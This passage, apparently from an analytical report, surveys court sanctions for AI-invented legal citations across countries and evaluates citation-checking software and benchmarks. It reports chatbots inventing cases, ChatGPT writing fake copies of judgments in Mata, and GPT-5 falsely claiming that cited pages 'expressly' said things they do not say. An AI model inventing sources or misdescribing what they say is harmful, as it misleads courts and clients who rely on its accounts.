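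Lawyers, as well as people without lawyers, have continued to submit false citations in England since then. In November 2026 two High Court judges called a senior Crown prosecutor's explanation for citing a non-existent case "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search. Bot Mutiny describes a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies in which a barrister based an argument on an invented ruling.

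### Fines, suspensions and honesty

American sanctions for false citations range from a warning to penalties that end a lawyer's career. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. The highest, $110,204 in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, combines two orders. These figures can include the other side's legal fees.

In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026), the share of American entries that included a monetary sanction fell from 19% in 2025 (97 of 524) to 9% between January and late July 2026 (58 of 668). Referrals to disciplinary bodies fell from 11% to 3%. These figures don't support Langham's view that courts are losing patience and giving fewer warnings. People without lawyers made up about 60% of the entries in both years, so a change in who files can't explain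 the drop. A likelier reason is that a court often begins by ordering an explanation of the citations and decides on a fine months later.

Courts usually punish lawyers more severely for dishonesty after a false citation is discovered than for the original mistake. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for filing an AI-drafted reply brief without checking it and for not being forthcoming when asked. According to Vaquill, the court added that a franker response would probably have led to a lighter sanction. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), another federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them for six months. The Board of Immigration Appeals then extended one lawyer's suspension to the immigration courts in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney* (2026). It did so under "reciprocal discipline", in which one authority adopts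 a sanction imposed by another.

The Supreme Court of Ohio imposed one of the most severe sanctions of late 2026. On 24 November it used its disciplinary power to indefinitely suspend a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). She had also neglected clients, represented them incompetently and owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, so the suspension does not show how the court would punish an otherwise careful lawyer for four invented cases.

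The pattern is similar in other common law countries. Mach (2026) reports in *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license* that an Ontario lawyer who lied about using ChatGPT was possibly the first in Canada to be suspended partly because of AI use. A British tribunal banned a foreign lawyer who repeatedly failed to check AI-assisted submissions, according to Dino (2026), in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*.

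### When a paid research tool supplied the error

In *United States v. Farris*, the case of the lawyer mentioned earlier who used CoCounsel, the judges became suspicious before checking any citations because his main brief had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief*, 2026). The state was paying him to represent a man appealing a drug trafficking sentence. The Sixth Circuit (2026) dealt only with the lawyer's conduct and left the appeal undecided.

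State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) reports that the court removed the lawyer from the case and denied him payment. The court assessed his conduct under Rule 5.3 of the American model rules for lawyers, which covers the supervision of nonlawyer assistants, and considered discipline under its own Local Rule 46. Treating a research tool like an assistant makes a lawyer responsible for its mistakes, however good its reputation. According to Vaquill, the court warned that errors remain a risk even with tools from trusted legal technology companies.

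Other cases show how much the reason for the mistake can matter:

- In *Lacey v. State Farm* (California, 2025), lawyers from two firms had used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. About nine of the 27 citations in their brief were wrong, and at least two of the authorities did not exist. A court-appointed official found conduct "tantamount to bad faith" and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.
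- In *Mercante v. Tarzia* (New York, October 2026), the author of the filings admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them, according to Demir.
- In *Gharavi v. Google* (California, January 2026), a declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that did not exist. The error came from Bloomberg Law, a subscription research service. Charlotin's entry records that the court refused sanctions because the conduct was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

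*Farris* shows that relying on a paid product is not in itself a defence. *Gharavi* best supports the argument that a trusted source can excuse a lawyer, but its outcome depended on the court's view that the mistake was innocent.

The database can't show which products fail most. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, only 117 name a tool. Vaquill estimates that 30 to 40 of those name a product sold to lawyers. In Pfefferkorn's older sample, 18 of the 34 cases that named a tool involved ChatGPT, six involved Westlaw's tools and three involved Lexis. A lawyer who used a respected product also has more reason to say so than one who used a free chatbot. When a lawyer used several tools, as in *Lacey*, the court may never find out which one made the mistake.

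### Decisions in civil law countries

Known decisions from civil law countries are far fewer, and several became known mainly because the legal press reported them. They still cover a wide range of errors and responses:

| Court | What was false | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cologne Local Court, Germany, July 2025 | Scholarly writing in a family case | Rebuke in the decision |
| Florence, Italy, March 2025 | Judgments of the Court of Cassation | No sanction |
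| Turin, Italy, September 2025 | Nothing clearly invented, but mostly irrelevant citations | €500 to each opponent |
| Orléans Administrative Court, France, December 2025 | About 15 references to case law | Request to check sources in future |
| Constitutional Court, Spain, September 2024 | 19 quotations from its own judgments | Reprimand and referral to the bar |
| Santa Catarina Court of Justice, Brazil, early 2025 | Judgments and scholarly writing | Fine of 10% of the value of the claim |
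| Tongzhou District Court, Beijing, China, 2025 | Two judgments | Criticism in the judgment |

The Cologne case (312 F 130/25) is the clearest example of a problem specific to civil law. The lawyer's argument rested on commentary and journal references, some of which did not exist or did not concern the point. The judge looked up the references and concluded that AI had apparently produced the text. He told the lawyer to stop, citing section 43a(3) of the Federal Lawyers' Act, which forbids lawyers to knowingly spread untruths. He did not fine the lawyer, because German procedure gives judges no general power to fine lawyers for false citations. The bar and special lawyers' courts handle professional discipline.

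Italian judges can impose a financial sanction under Article 96 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which penalises a party that litigates in bad faith or with gross negligence. The court can order a payment on its own initiative. In the Florence case, a trademark and copyright dispute over designs on T-shirts, one party's lawyer submitted false citations and the opposing side asked for this sanction. The lawyer explained that a colleague had found the judgments with ChatGPT. The court disapproved of the failure to check them but refused the sanction, because the party had made the same arguments from the start and the false citations only reinforced them.

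The Turin court applied the same article to a party that had challenged a demand for unpaid contributions. The party's filing, written with the help of AI, was a disorderly collection of abstract and mostly irrelevant citations, and its objections were plainly unfounded. The court ordered the party to pay even though its citations were apparently real, whereas the Florence court ordered no payment from a party that had cited invented judgments. Both decisions depended on whether the underlying argument was serious. The lenient approach in Florence is not a general rule in Italy. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Precedents in Siracusa Court* (2026) reports that a court in Siracusa sanctioned a lawyer whose filing cited four invented precedents.

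The administrative court in Orléans asked the claimant's lawyer to make sure in future that references were not "hallucinations". French administrative courts can fine a claimant up to €10,000 for an abusive claim, but a weak claim with false citations is not necessarily abusive, and the court did not impose a fine.

The Spanish Constitutional Court reprimanded a lawyer for showing a lack of respect for the court after finding that 19 passages he had put in quotation marks did not appear in its judgments. He blamed a faulty database, but the court said the cause did not matter because he was responsible for checking whatever he filed. Later Spanish courts have imposed harsher penalties. The OECD's *Spanish Lawyer Fined for Using AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations* (2026) reports that a lawyer in the Canary Islands was fined €840 for more than 25 invented citations to the Supreme and Constitutional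 Courts, which the regional high court treated as a serious breach of professional and procedural duties.

The Brazilian fine was the heaviest in the table relative to the size of the dispute. The lawyer said he had used ChatGPT inadvertently. The court fined the appellant for bad-faith litigation under the Code of Civil Procedure and notified the bar. Charlotin codes the earliest Brazilian entry in the database, from April 2023, as an invented exhibit rather than a false authority. In that case, the Superior Electoral Court imposed a fine over a "fable" that a lawyer had written with ChatGPT and attached to a request to intervene.

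In a Beijing case about who really owned some company shares, a lawyer cited two judgments whose facts matched his client's situation suspiciously well. One supposedly came from a Shanghai court and had the docket number 12345, but the judge looked up that number and found a case with different facts. The lawyer admitted that he had taken both judgments from an AI tool without checking them. The court gave them no weight and criticised him in its judgment.

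### Precedent or procedure

heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026) takes the same view as Corbo, that false citations are a bigger problem where the law relies on precedent. If this also explained the sanctions, civil law courts should treat invented judgments more mildly.

The Florence decision offers some support. The court could assess the arguments without the invented judgments, so the false citations had very little effect. But an American or English judge can also ignore a false citation and decide the case on real law. According to Charlotin, a Texas appeals court in *Suday v. Suday* found that almost all the cases in a party's supplementary brief seemed fictitious, then decided the appeal on its merits and gave only a warning.

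Other decisions go against the theory. The judgments of Spain's Constitutional Court bind Spanish judges, yet inventing quotations from them led only to a reprimand. The Federal Labour Court's rejection of a complaint that cited invented judgments was harsher than most American sanctions, because the client lost the chance to have the complaint heard.

Procedure explains more of the difference. An American federal judge can fine the lawyer directly under Rule 11. In Germany, lawyers are disciplined mostly outside the courtroom, and courts in Turin and Santa Catarina penalized the client. A decision from Cologne can look mild because the judge had few options, and any later response from the bar may never become public.

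Differences in cost rules also inflate the American figures. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so an order to pay the opponent's fees is an extra penalty. In Germany and Italy the loser normally pays much of the winner's costs even without misconduct. England has binding precedent, like the United States, but follows the same general rule on costs as Germany and Italy. The two payments of £2,000 in *Ayinde* are closer to the Spanish and Italian amounts than to the six-figure total in Oregon.

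Québec is a useful comparison because its private law is based on a civil code, while its courts work much like those in the rest of Canada. In October 2025, its Superior Court ordered a man without a lawyer to pay C$5,000 for AI-invented citations in *Specter Aviation v. Laprade*. It did so under article 342 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which allows it to punish serious breaches in the conduct of a case. That is more than most Americans without lawyers have had to pay. In another Québec case from late 2025, however, the court gave only a warning.

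Severity also varies a great deal within a single system. Kegler Brown, an American law firm, compares *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, which another federal appeals court decided four days earlier. Both courts said that lawyers must check AI-generated work, but they disagreed on how harshly to treat lawyers who don't. Given this variation within one country, a few decisions from Italy or Germany can't establish how severe civil law courts are in general. Those decisions do make it doubtful that non-binding precedent is the main reason for the milder outcomes.

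### False citations in judges' own texts

The principle that the court knows the law offers protection only if judges check the citations. They don't always, and some have introduced false citations themselves. By April 2026, one tracker had recorded 1,345 incidents involving 509 lawyers, 803 people without lawyers and 16 judges, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). These totals are as incomplete as the others, and a judge's mistake may be less likely to be discovered because usually only another court or a determined party will point it out.

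In 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion after a lawyer in the case noticed errors in it and wrote to the court. According to *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026), the opinion contained invented quotations, misdescribed rulings and a reference to a case that apparently never existed. Neals later told the US Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT.

American trial judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side, so false citations in a lawyer's draft can also end up in a court order. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia court relied on two judgments that did not exist when it refused to reopen a divorce. They appeared to come from the draft order prepared by the husband's lawyer. The state's Court of Appeals set the order aside in June 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500, partly because the appeal brief contained more false citations.

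False citations have also appeared in court in Brazil, a civil law country. In 2023 a federal judge in the state of Acre issued a judgment citing decisions of the Superior Court of Justice that ChatGPT had made up. The losing party's lawyer noticed, and the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazilian judges, opened an inquiry. The judge attributed the mistake to a member of staff. He had a duty to find the law himself, but this did not prevent the error and may have made it more harmful, since neither party could challenge the citations before he ruled.

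When a court identifies an invented case, it usually has to name the case in its judgment, so the false citation enters the databases that lawyers search. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) examines how Westlaw and Lexis mark these citations so that nobody mistakes them for real authorities.

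## Software that checks legal citations

Software could have caught most of the invented judgments in these cases before anyone filed them, because looking up a citation in a database takes seconds. But a real authority can still be the wrong one to cite, so a full check also covers whether it was in force on the relevant date and, hardest to establish, whether it supports the statement.

Suppose a brief says that a German landlord has six months to claim for damage, and cites section 548 of the Civil Code. A checker looks for section 548 in a list of provisions, finds the version that applied when the tenant returned the flat, and compares its text with the claim. The first two steps require only good records, but the comparison usually requires a language model.

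### Looking up an authority

The checker first extracts the citations from the text and puts them in a standard form. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a strict procedure for statutes, in which the software finds the real provision that most resembles the quoted text. The citation passes only if the law's name (or an accepted alias) and the number match, and the quoted words appear exactly in the official text.

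Software that requires an exact match can reject valid quotations. For example, a writer may quote the opening words of a section and the one sub-item that applies, skipping the text between them. *GRACE* (2026), a project on Canadian law, found that a language model often did this, so its software accepts a quotation if every piece appears word for word in the act. However, this check may also accept a quotation that leaves out an exception.

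A lookup can also flag real citations as false if its index is incomplete. A fuller index reduced the share of seemingly false citations in Ovcharov's 400 Ukrainian answers from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%. Four commercial models had each answered the same 100 questions. The first index listed the provisions cited in about 33,000 court decisions, and the fuller one listed those cited in 58 million decisions.

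A small collection will miss most articles that courts seldom cite. If each citation in the full collection has a probability *p* of being in the small one, an article with *k* citations appears in the small index with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The thin index held about one citation record for every 700 in the fuller one. At that rate, an article with 1,000 citations had a 76% chance of appearing, and an article with 100 citations had a 13% chance. Ovcharov used this calculation to predict the four models' scores on the thin index and was off by an average of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 15–21% figures therefore mostly measured how often courts cite the articles the models named.

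The thin index rejected 54 real articles cited in a separate system's answers, including the whole Customs Code chapter on liability for customs offences (Articles 461 to 466).

With the fuller index, only four of the 1,108 different articles that he looked up were missing:

| Missing article | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Housing Code, Article 393 | Invented, since the code ends at Article 193 |
| Civil Code, Article 1522 | Invented, since the code ends at Article 1308 |
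| Labour Code, Article 210 | Real, but no collected decision cites it |
| Labour Code, Article 261 | Repealed, invented or missing from the legislation register |

The lookup returns "not found" for all four. To distinguish an invented article from a repealed one or a gap in the collection, a checker needs the last article number of each code, every past edition with its repealed provisions, and a record of what the collection leaves out. Even then, a case like Article 261 can remain unresolved. Ovcharov suspected that it had been repealed because the nearby Articles 262 and 264 are also missing from the legislation register.

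*NitiBench+* gives no verdict on citations that can't be checked against its Thai collection, such as a section of a repealed law whose text the collection lacks. That seems the right rule, but the best models' very low rates of invented citations therefore cover only the citations the software could check.

Ovcharov concludes that existence checks can catch made-up article numbers but can't rank models, because all four models scored too close to 100% to tell apart when the fuller index was used. This is convincing for codes, but for American judgments, existence checks did distinguish between successive versions of ChatGPT.

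### Checking the date

The date check needs dated versions of statutes and a citator for judgments. A record of current status is not enough. *LegalCiteTrust*, the test of Chinese research reports, gives a law full marks for existence if it is in effect and half marks if it has expired. Under that rule, a report would lose marks for correctly citing the old statutes that still govern a guarantee from 2016.

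Records of amendments are often incomplete, so a developer might ask a language model to catch missing amendments. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this on 48 internet technical standards that newer standards had replaced. They chose standards instead of statutes because the publisher keeps its own record of replacements. They gave the models an answer that cited the old standard, along with the titles, dates and summaries of both documents.

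When the researchers added a correct line from the record, the models caught nearly every outdated citation, but so would a simple lookup. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements, so that the record wrongly listed 24 old standards as in force:

| Model | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the faulty record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
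| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

When warned that the record might be incomplete, every model except Gemma again caught most of the problems it had stopped catching. The warning also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced. Legislatures often amend statutes, so these false alarms would probably be a bigger problem in law. It seems safer to run the lookup and the model separately and have a person review any disagreement between them.

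### Comparing the source with the statement

Removing non-existent citations doesn't fix the ones that remain. In one *LegalCiteTrust* experiment, a language model revised reports using feedback on which citations did not exist, and the average reliability score rose from 0.74 to 0.81. When the feedback also identified sources the reports had misdescribed or misapplied, the score reached 0.89. The same software supplied the feedback and the scores, so the size of the second gain is uncertain. But after the existence check alone, the remaining judgments supported the claims they were cited for slightly less well than before.

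Verma tested the support check on American judgments by altering real citations and giving models the text of the cited source. Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the citations he had replaced with an unrelated case. When he changed only the page number within the right case, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

One altered citation supported the proposition that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page number from the correct 364 to 371, which discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed to the page a sentence that isn't there. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, GPT-5 claimed in its explanation that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" said something it did not say. A lawyer therefore can't rely on GPT-5's explanation when it accepts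 a citation.

Ordinary text comparison would have caught many of the wrong page citations that GPT-5 missed. When the brief or opinion had quoted the source, the quoted words were absent from the cited page in 92% of these misses. Stricter instructions raised the share of wrong pages caught in court opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, but they also increased false alarms by up to 25 points.

*When Citations Mislead?* tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court from 2024 and 2025. The decisions support a quarter of the claims and contradict half, and the remaining quarter add something the decision doesn't contain. Given the full decision, the models classified each claim with an accuracy of 81% to 97%.

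On average, the models wrongly marked as supported 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of the claims that it neither supported nor contradicted. For the second group, the error rate ranged from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 49% for Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model. Claims that added a plausible precedent the court had never cited were the hardest for the models to classify correctly.

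Some of these errors are debatable. One claim described a case as an appeal over "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision identifies that offence only by its section number, so the benchmark counts the claim as unsupported, but a lawyer who knows the section would call it accurate. Gemini 3 Flash had the best score, but it also seems to have written the claims, which may have helped it.

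The seven models often made different mistakes. Only eight claims produced errors in all of them, so a second model could catch many of the first one's errors.

### The Princeton test

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues at Princeton tested whether an agent could check both that a cited case exists and that it supports the claim it is cited for. They used 1,300 excerpts. Of these, 1,000 came from American appellate briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers added errors to half of them. The other 300 were statements of case holdings written by older models. The agent extracted the citations, looked them up in CourtListener, opened the judgments and searched the web. On the 390 excerpts set aside for testing, GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%.

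Recall (*R*) is the share of the real errors that the checker flags. Precision (*P*) is the share of its flags that point to a real error. F1 combines them as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), so the precision follows from the other two numbers:

*P* = F1 × *R* / (2*R* − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.408

The paper reports the same figure, 40.8%. Out of 100 flags, about 41 would be real errors and 59 would be false alarms. The software would also miss 16% of all errors.

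The flags would be less useful on a careful brief. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contain an error. If only 3% of a brief's citations did, and correct citations drew false alarms at the same rate as in the test, about one flag in 16 would mark a real error. This estimate is rough because the agent also flags quotations and holdings, but a lawyer who finds 15 false alarms for every error may well stop reading the flags.

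Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.8 model, had a better F1 score of 68.8%. Its precision was 76.1%, but its recall was only 62.8%. Anyone who mainly fears a missed error might still prefer GPT-5:

| Error | Caught by GPT-5 | Caught by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and number from different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
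| Misstated content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |

The top row probably overstates both agents' performance, because Liu and colleagues made up the non-existent cases by citing series of law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". A chatbot's invented citation will often name a real series.

Missing data explains part of the trouble with page numbers. About 20% of the judgments the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. For many cases, page numbers are available only in Westlaw and Lexis. The test also included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 flagged 25% of them as errors, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. Incomplete coverage is also the problem with the Ukrainian index.

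GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although the median excerpt contains only two citations. It reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of excerpts. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations, so checking it in full could be slow and expensive. But the agent did find more than ten real mistakes that lawyers had made before chatbots existed, including "Plyer v. Doe" for the Supreme Court case *Plyler v. Doe*.

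### When the right authority is missing

A checker must also be able to report that none of the available authorities supports a statement. In his October 2026 experiment, Demir removed the right holding from some questions, and the most cautious ordinary language model still picked a wrong one in 38% of them. He also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, TypeSafe's Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30.1% of the questions that lacked the right one. However, it also declined to choose in 26.2% of the questions where the right holding was present, compared with 4.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

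Combining two models worked better. Gemini alone gave a wrong holding in 18.4% of all questions. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if Perplexity's decision model chose the same option, that share fell to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. This is about one extra unnecessary review for each wrong holding avoided, which is worthwhile if a wrong citation can lead to a sanction and a review takes a few minutes.

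The trade-off may be less favourable in practice, because Demir chose to leave the right holding out of 31% of the questions. The models also saw only the passage that cited the case, not the case itself, so the experiment tests whether models decline when they should but provides little evidence of how well they would check a source they can read.

### Codes and judgments

Software can check whether a cited authority exists more easily for code articles than for judgments, because a code is a short public list with a known last number, while judgments are numerous and often unpublished. In *LegalCiteTrust*, the software agreed with a human expert on whether an authority existed for 98.8% of the laws and 86.9% of the judgments. But passing this check is weaker evidence that a citation is correct when it cites a code article, because a wrong article number usually belongs to another real article.

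The difficulty of checking a cited judgment depends more on whether it is published than on whether it is binding. Unlike Germany, Canada has a free database, CanLII, with nearly all judgments since 2001. Liu and colleagues quote an Ontario tribunal's remark that checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

Checking whether a source was good law on a given date is easier for judgments than for codes if the software has a citator, because the text of a judgment doesn't change. Without a citator, codes are easier to check in countries that publish past versions for free. CourtListener doesn't record whether a judgment is still good law.

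The evidence is mixed on whether cited sources support the claims made about them. Verma and Liu and colleagues tested only citations to judgments. In *LegalCiteTrust*, reports written with statute and case search described laws more faithfully (average score 0.94) than judgments (0.81). A report by another system cited a real Chinese appeal judgment for the view that a clause in a family property agreement was a gift contract, but this was one party's argument, which the court had rejected.

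Judgments are not necessarily harder to check than laws once the software has the text. Its labels for whether a source supported the claim matched the expert's for 96% of judgments and 86% of laws, though the sample had only 67 judgments. An article of a law is shorter than a judgment, but it may not contain the whole rule. For example, a checker that reads only section 548 of the German Civil Code could wrongly approve the statement that a Munich landlord can no longer deduct old damage from the deposit. Section 215 allows that deduction.

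## What lawyers should have to verify

Even good checking software often accepts a real source that doesn't support the statement, so a person still has to read the source. Verifying a citation means opening the source, confirming that it exists and was in force on the relevant date, and reading enough to tell whether it supports the statement. Asking the chatbot for a copy of the judgment doesn't count as verification; in *Mata*, ChatGPT also wrote the copies that the lawyers submitted.

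### The argument for a personal duty

The usual argument for making the signing lawyer responsible runs like this:

1. A lawyer's signature vouches for the filing.
2. The lawyer is able to check the citations.
3. If the lawyer doesn't check them, the court and the other side have to do it at their own expense.
4. The signing lawyer must therefore make sure that someone checks every citation, and answers for any errors.

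Lawyers call such a duty "non-delegable". The lawyer can hand the work of checking to somebody else, but keeps the responsibility.

The first premise is true wherever the rules give a signature that meaning, as Rule 11 does in American federal courts. Germany's Federal Labour Court seems to have relied on a similar idea when it held that a filing with invented judgments did not meet the requirement of representation by a lawyer. But lawyers don't file letters of advice with a court, so for advice the duty has to come from what they owe the client.

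The second premise is mostly true of statutes, which are usually free, and of judgments in a country like Canada, but less so of German commentaries, unpublished local court decisions and the page numbers of many American cases. Help can also cost money, as with the library service offered in the New Zealand Law Society's *AI tools for legal research*, which charges lawyers to check citations. Lawyers with small budgets may not trust software to do the checking either. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research.

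Unequal access to sources is a poor reason to lower the standard for verification, though it is a good argument for free databases. A lawyer who can't open a source can leave it out, or cite the publication that mentions it and disclose that the citation is secondhand. Clients of poorer firms will be at a disadvantage because their lawyers will have fewer authorities to cite, but a brief with false citations would usually hurt them more.

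The premise is weakest for people without lawyers, who make up most of the American entries in Charlotin's database. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal problems, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority described checking the advice by comparing several models, and some asked other users before acting. Most accounts mentioned no check, though some of these people may have checked without saying so. Comparing models is not a very good check, since models in the Colombian test tended to make the same mistakes. A court can reasonably expect someone without legal training to find out whether a case exists, but judging whether it supports an argument is much harder.

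The third premise is strongest for invented authorities. A lawyer can confirm that a judgment exists by opening it before citing it, whereas an opponent who can't find an invented one may have to search several databases and write to the court before concluding that it doesn't exist. An invented judgment can also cause problems beyond the case. UNC Law Library describes how, when the judge in *Mata* attached one to his opinion as a warning, Westlaw and Lexis both briefly carried its full text, with working links to its citations. The premise is weaker for misapplied authorities, because a careful opponent would read the important judgments anyway.

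The threat of sanctions gives lawyers a reason of their own to check. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still verify AI-written briefs because failing to check costs them more than checking. Fines alone can't achieve this. Suppose 10% of unchecked briefs contain a false citation, a fifth of those lead to a fine, and the fine is $3,000, the American median. The expected fine is then

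0.10 × 0.20 × $3,000 = $60

which pays for very little of a lawyer's time. Malpractice claims and damage to a lawyer's reputation, which the paper also counts, raise the stakes considerably. Even so, its statement that attorneys now check such briefs before filing is too optimistic, given the more than 2,300 entries in the database.

### Colleagues, local counsel and paid tools

A partner who signs a brief has rarely done all the research. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, the main American ethics guidance on generative AI, allows lawyers to draw on other people's expertise to meet their duties, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026). An associate or a librarian can therefore do the reading, provided the partner knows it was done. A short record of who opened each source and which passage they read would be enough.

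Local counsel, the lawyers admitted to the local court who sign papers that another firm wrote, are in a more awkward position because they often sign shortly before a deadline. Florida's new rule makes no exception for them, since every signer vouches for the authorities. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* also covers people who don't normally sign. It requires everyone who helped draft a filing to certify that a human reviewed any AI-written text for accuracy and that all citations refer to real authorities.

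The Colorado approach applies to the person who used the tool, who should know best what needs checking. However, each signer may certify that "the filer or another human" did the review, so several people could sign, each believing another had done it. Local counsel should at least look up every citation themselves, which takes minutes, and ask the other firm for its record of who read what.

Lawyers more often give the excuse that they relied on a reputable paid tool. In a general order on AI, the Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel (2025) contrasts generative AI platforms with traditional databases "curated by human beings". The contrast is useful, but it no longer separates one product from another, because Westlaw and Lexis offer both. A lawyer can normally trust the text of a judgment in these databases, but the Stanford test found that the AI tool's description of that text can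 be wrong.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that false answers are a foreseeable engineering risk, which weakens a lawyer's excuse of not knowing about them. It lists ethics guidance from the American Bar Association and four states telling lawyers to understand a tool's limits before using it for clients. It seems right that honest trust in a good product should reduce the penalty, as in *Gharavi*, but not remove the duty to open the source.

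### Whether checking uses up the time saved

The best-known objection is that proper checking uses up the time the tool saved. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that AI has no connection to reality and that users can't see how it reached an answer, while lawyers owe strict duties of honesty and must not mislead the court. He concludes that gains in efficiency will create a correspondingly greater need for manual checking, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. In a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis and explains that the more people trust AI, the more damaging its mistakes become.

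If a brief has 20 citations and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes three hours and 20 minutes. If the tool saved five hours of research and drafting, the lawyer still saves an hour and 40 minutes overall. If it saved only three hours, the lawyer loses 20 minutes.

But this comparison counts all the reading as extra work created by AI. A lawyer who researches by hand also has to read the 20 sources, usually while looking for them. AI adds the time spent on sources that turn out to be false or useless, plus any time lost on reading the lawyer would otherwise have done more efficiently. The paradox is a better argument against products whose promised savings depend on lawyers not reading the sources.

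The word "correspondingly" is also doubtful. Mistakes may do more harm as trust grows, but that makes checking more important, not slower. Checking time depends mainly on the number and length of the sources. It could rise if AI leads lawyers to cite more, which is plausible, since OpenAI's o3 cited about six times as many authorities per answer as GPT-4o in the Japanese bar exam study.

LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* reports Yuvaraj's view that automated checking doesn't solve the problem, because the checker may have the same weaknesses as the tool. This objection applies to a language model that judges whether a source supports a claim, but hardly to ordinary software that looks up a docket number or compares a quotation with the original.

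There is little direct evidence for or against the paradox. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply, objects that the paper has no robust new data and that lawyers use AI for the parts of a file where it helps. The students in the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues mostly worked faster with AI. This counts against the strong version of the paradox, though their times included only the checking they chose to do. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) concludes more modestly that low-stakes tasks need little checking and core legal work needs much more.

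Even if Yuvaraj is right, lawyers wouldn't be entitled to check less. They would have a reason to use AI less for research.

### If the court must know the law anyway

A different objection applies in civil law systems. If the judge must find the law anyway, a citation in a brief is only a suggestion, and it isn't obvious why making a bad one should breach a lawyer's duty.

One reply is that a citation also makes a factual claim, that a certain court decided a certain case on a certain date. The judge's knowledge of the law can't make that claim true. The Cologne judge reasoned this way when he relied on the ban on knowingly spreading untruths. The word "knowingly" limits the argument, because a lawyer who trusted a chatbot may have believed the citation. The ban clearly covers someone who keeps defending a citation after learning that it is false. It arguably also covers someone who presents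 a source they haven't read as if they had.

The duty of competence applies regardless of what the lawyer believed. CCBE (2025), which represents Europe's bars and law societies, takes this approach in its guide to generative AI, under which lawyers are responsible for their advice and for what they tell courts, and competence includes understanding the tools they use. The guide also mentions loyalty to the client and respect for the fair administration of justice. In its summary of the guide, RAK Hamburg, the city's bar association, adds a concern about independence, because lawyers who adopt biased AI output without questioning it no longer give objective advice.

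The duty of care to the client is probably the best reply, because the client relies on the lawyer before any judge is involved. If a lawyer wrongly tells a Munich landlord that his claim for the damaged floor is worthless, the landlord will return the deposit and no court will correct the advice. The maxim doesn't fully protect the lawyer in litigation either, because the BGH has held in liability cases that lawyers must try to protect their clients from the court's legal mistakes.

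The judge's duty may even make false citations more of a nuisance, since a conscientious judge will look each one up. The objection does support a milder sanction when the code plainly answers the question and the false citation changed nothing, but lawyers should still have a duty to verify what they cite.

### What current rules require

Most of these duties are older than chatbots, or as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, "The rule is the old one". Opinion 512 (July 2024) applies the existing duties of competence, confidentiality, communication and candour to generative AI, and India's rules for advocates impose the same duties without naming the technology. Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer checks should be proportional to the task. This standard is flexible, but it doesn't specify which checks a lawyer can skip when short of time.

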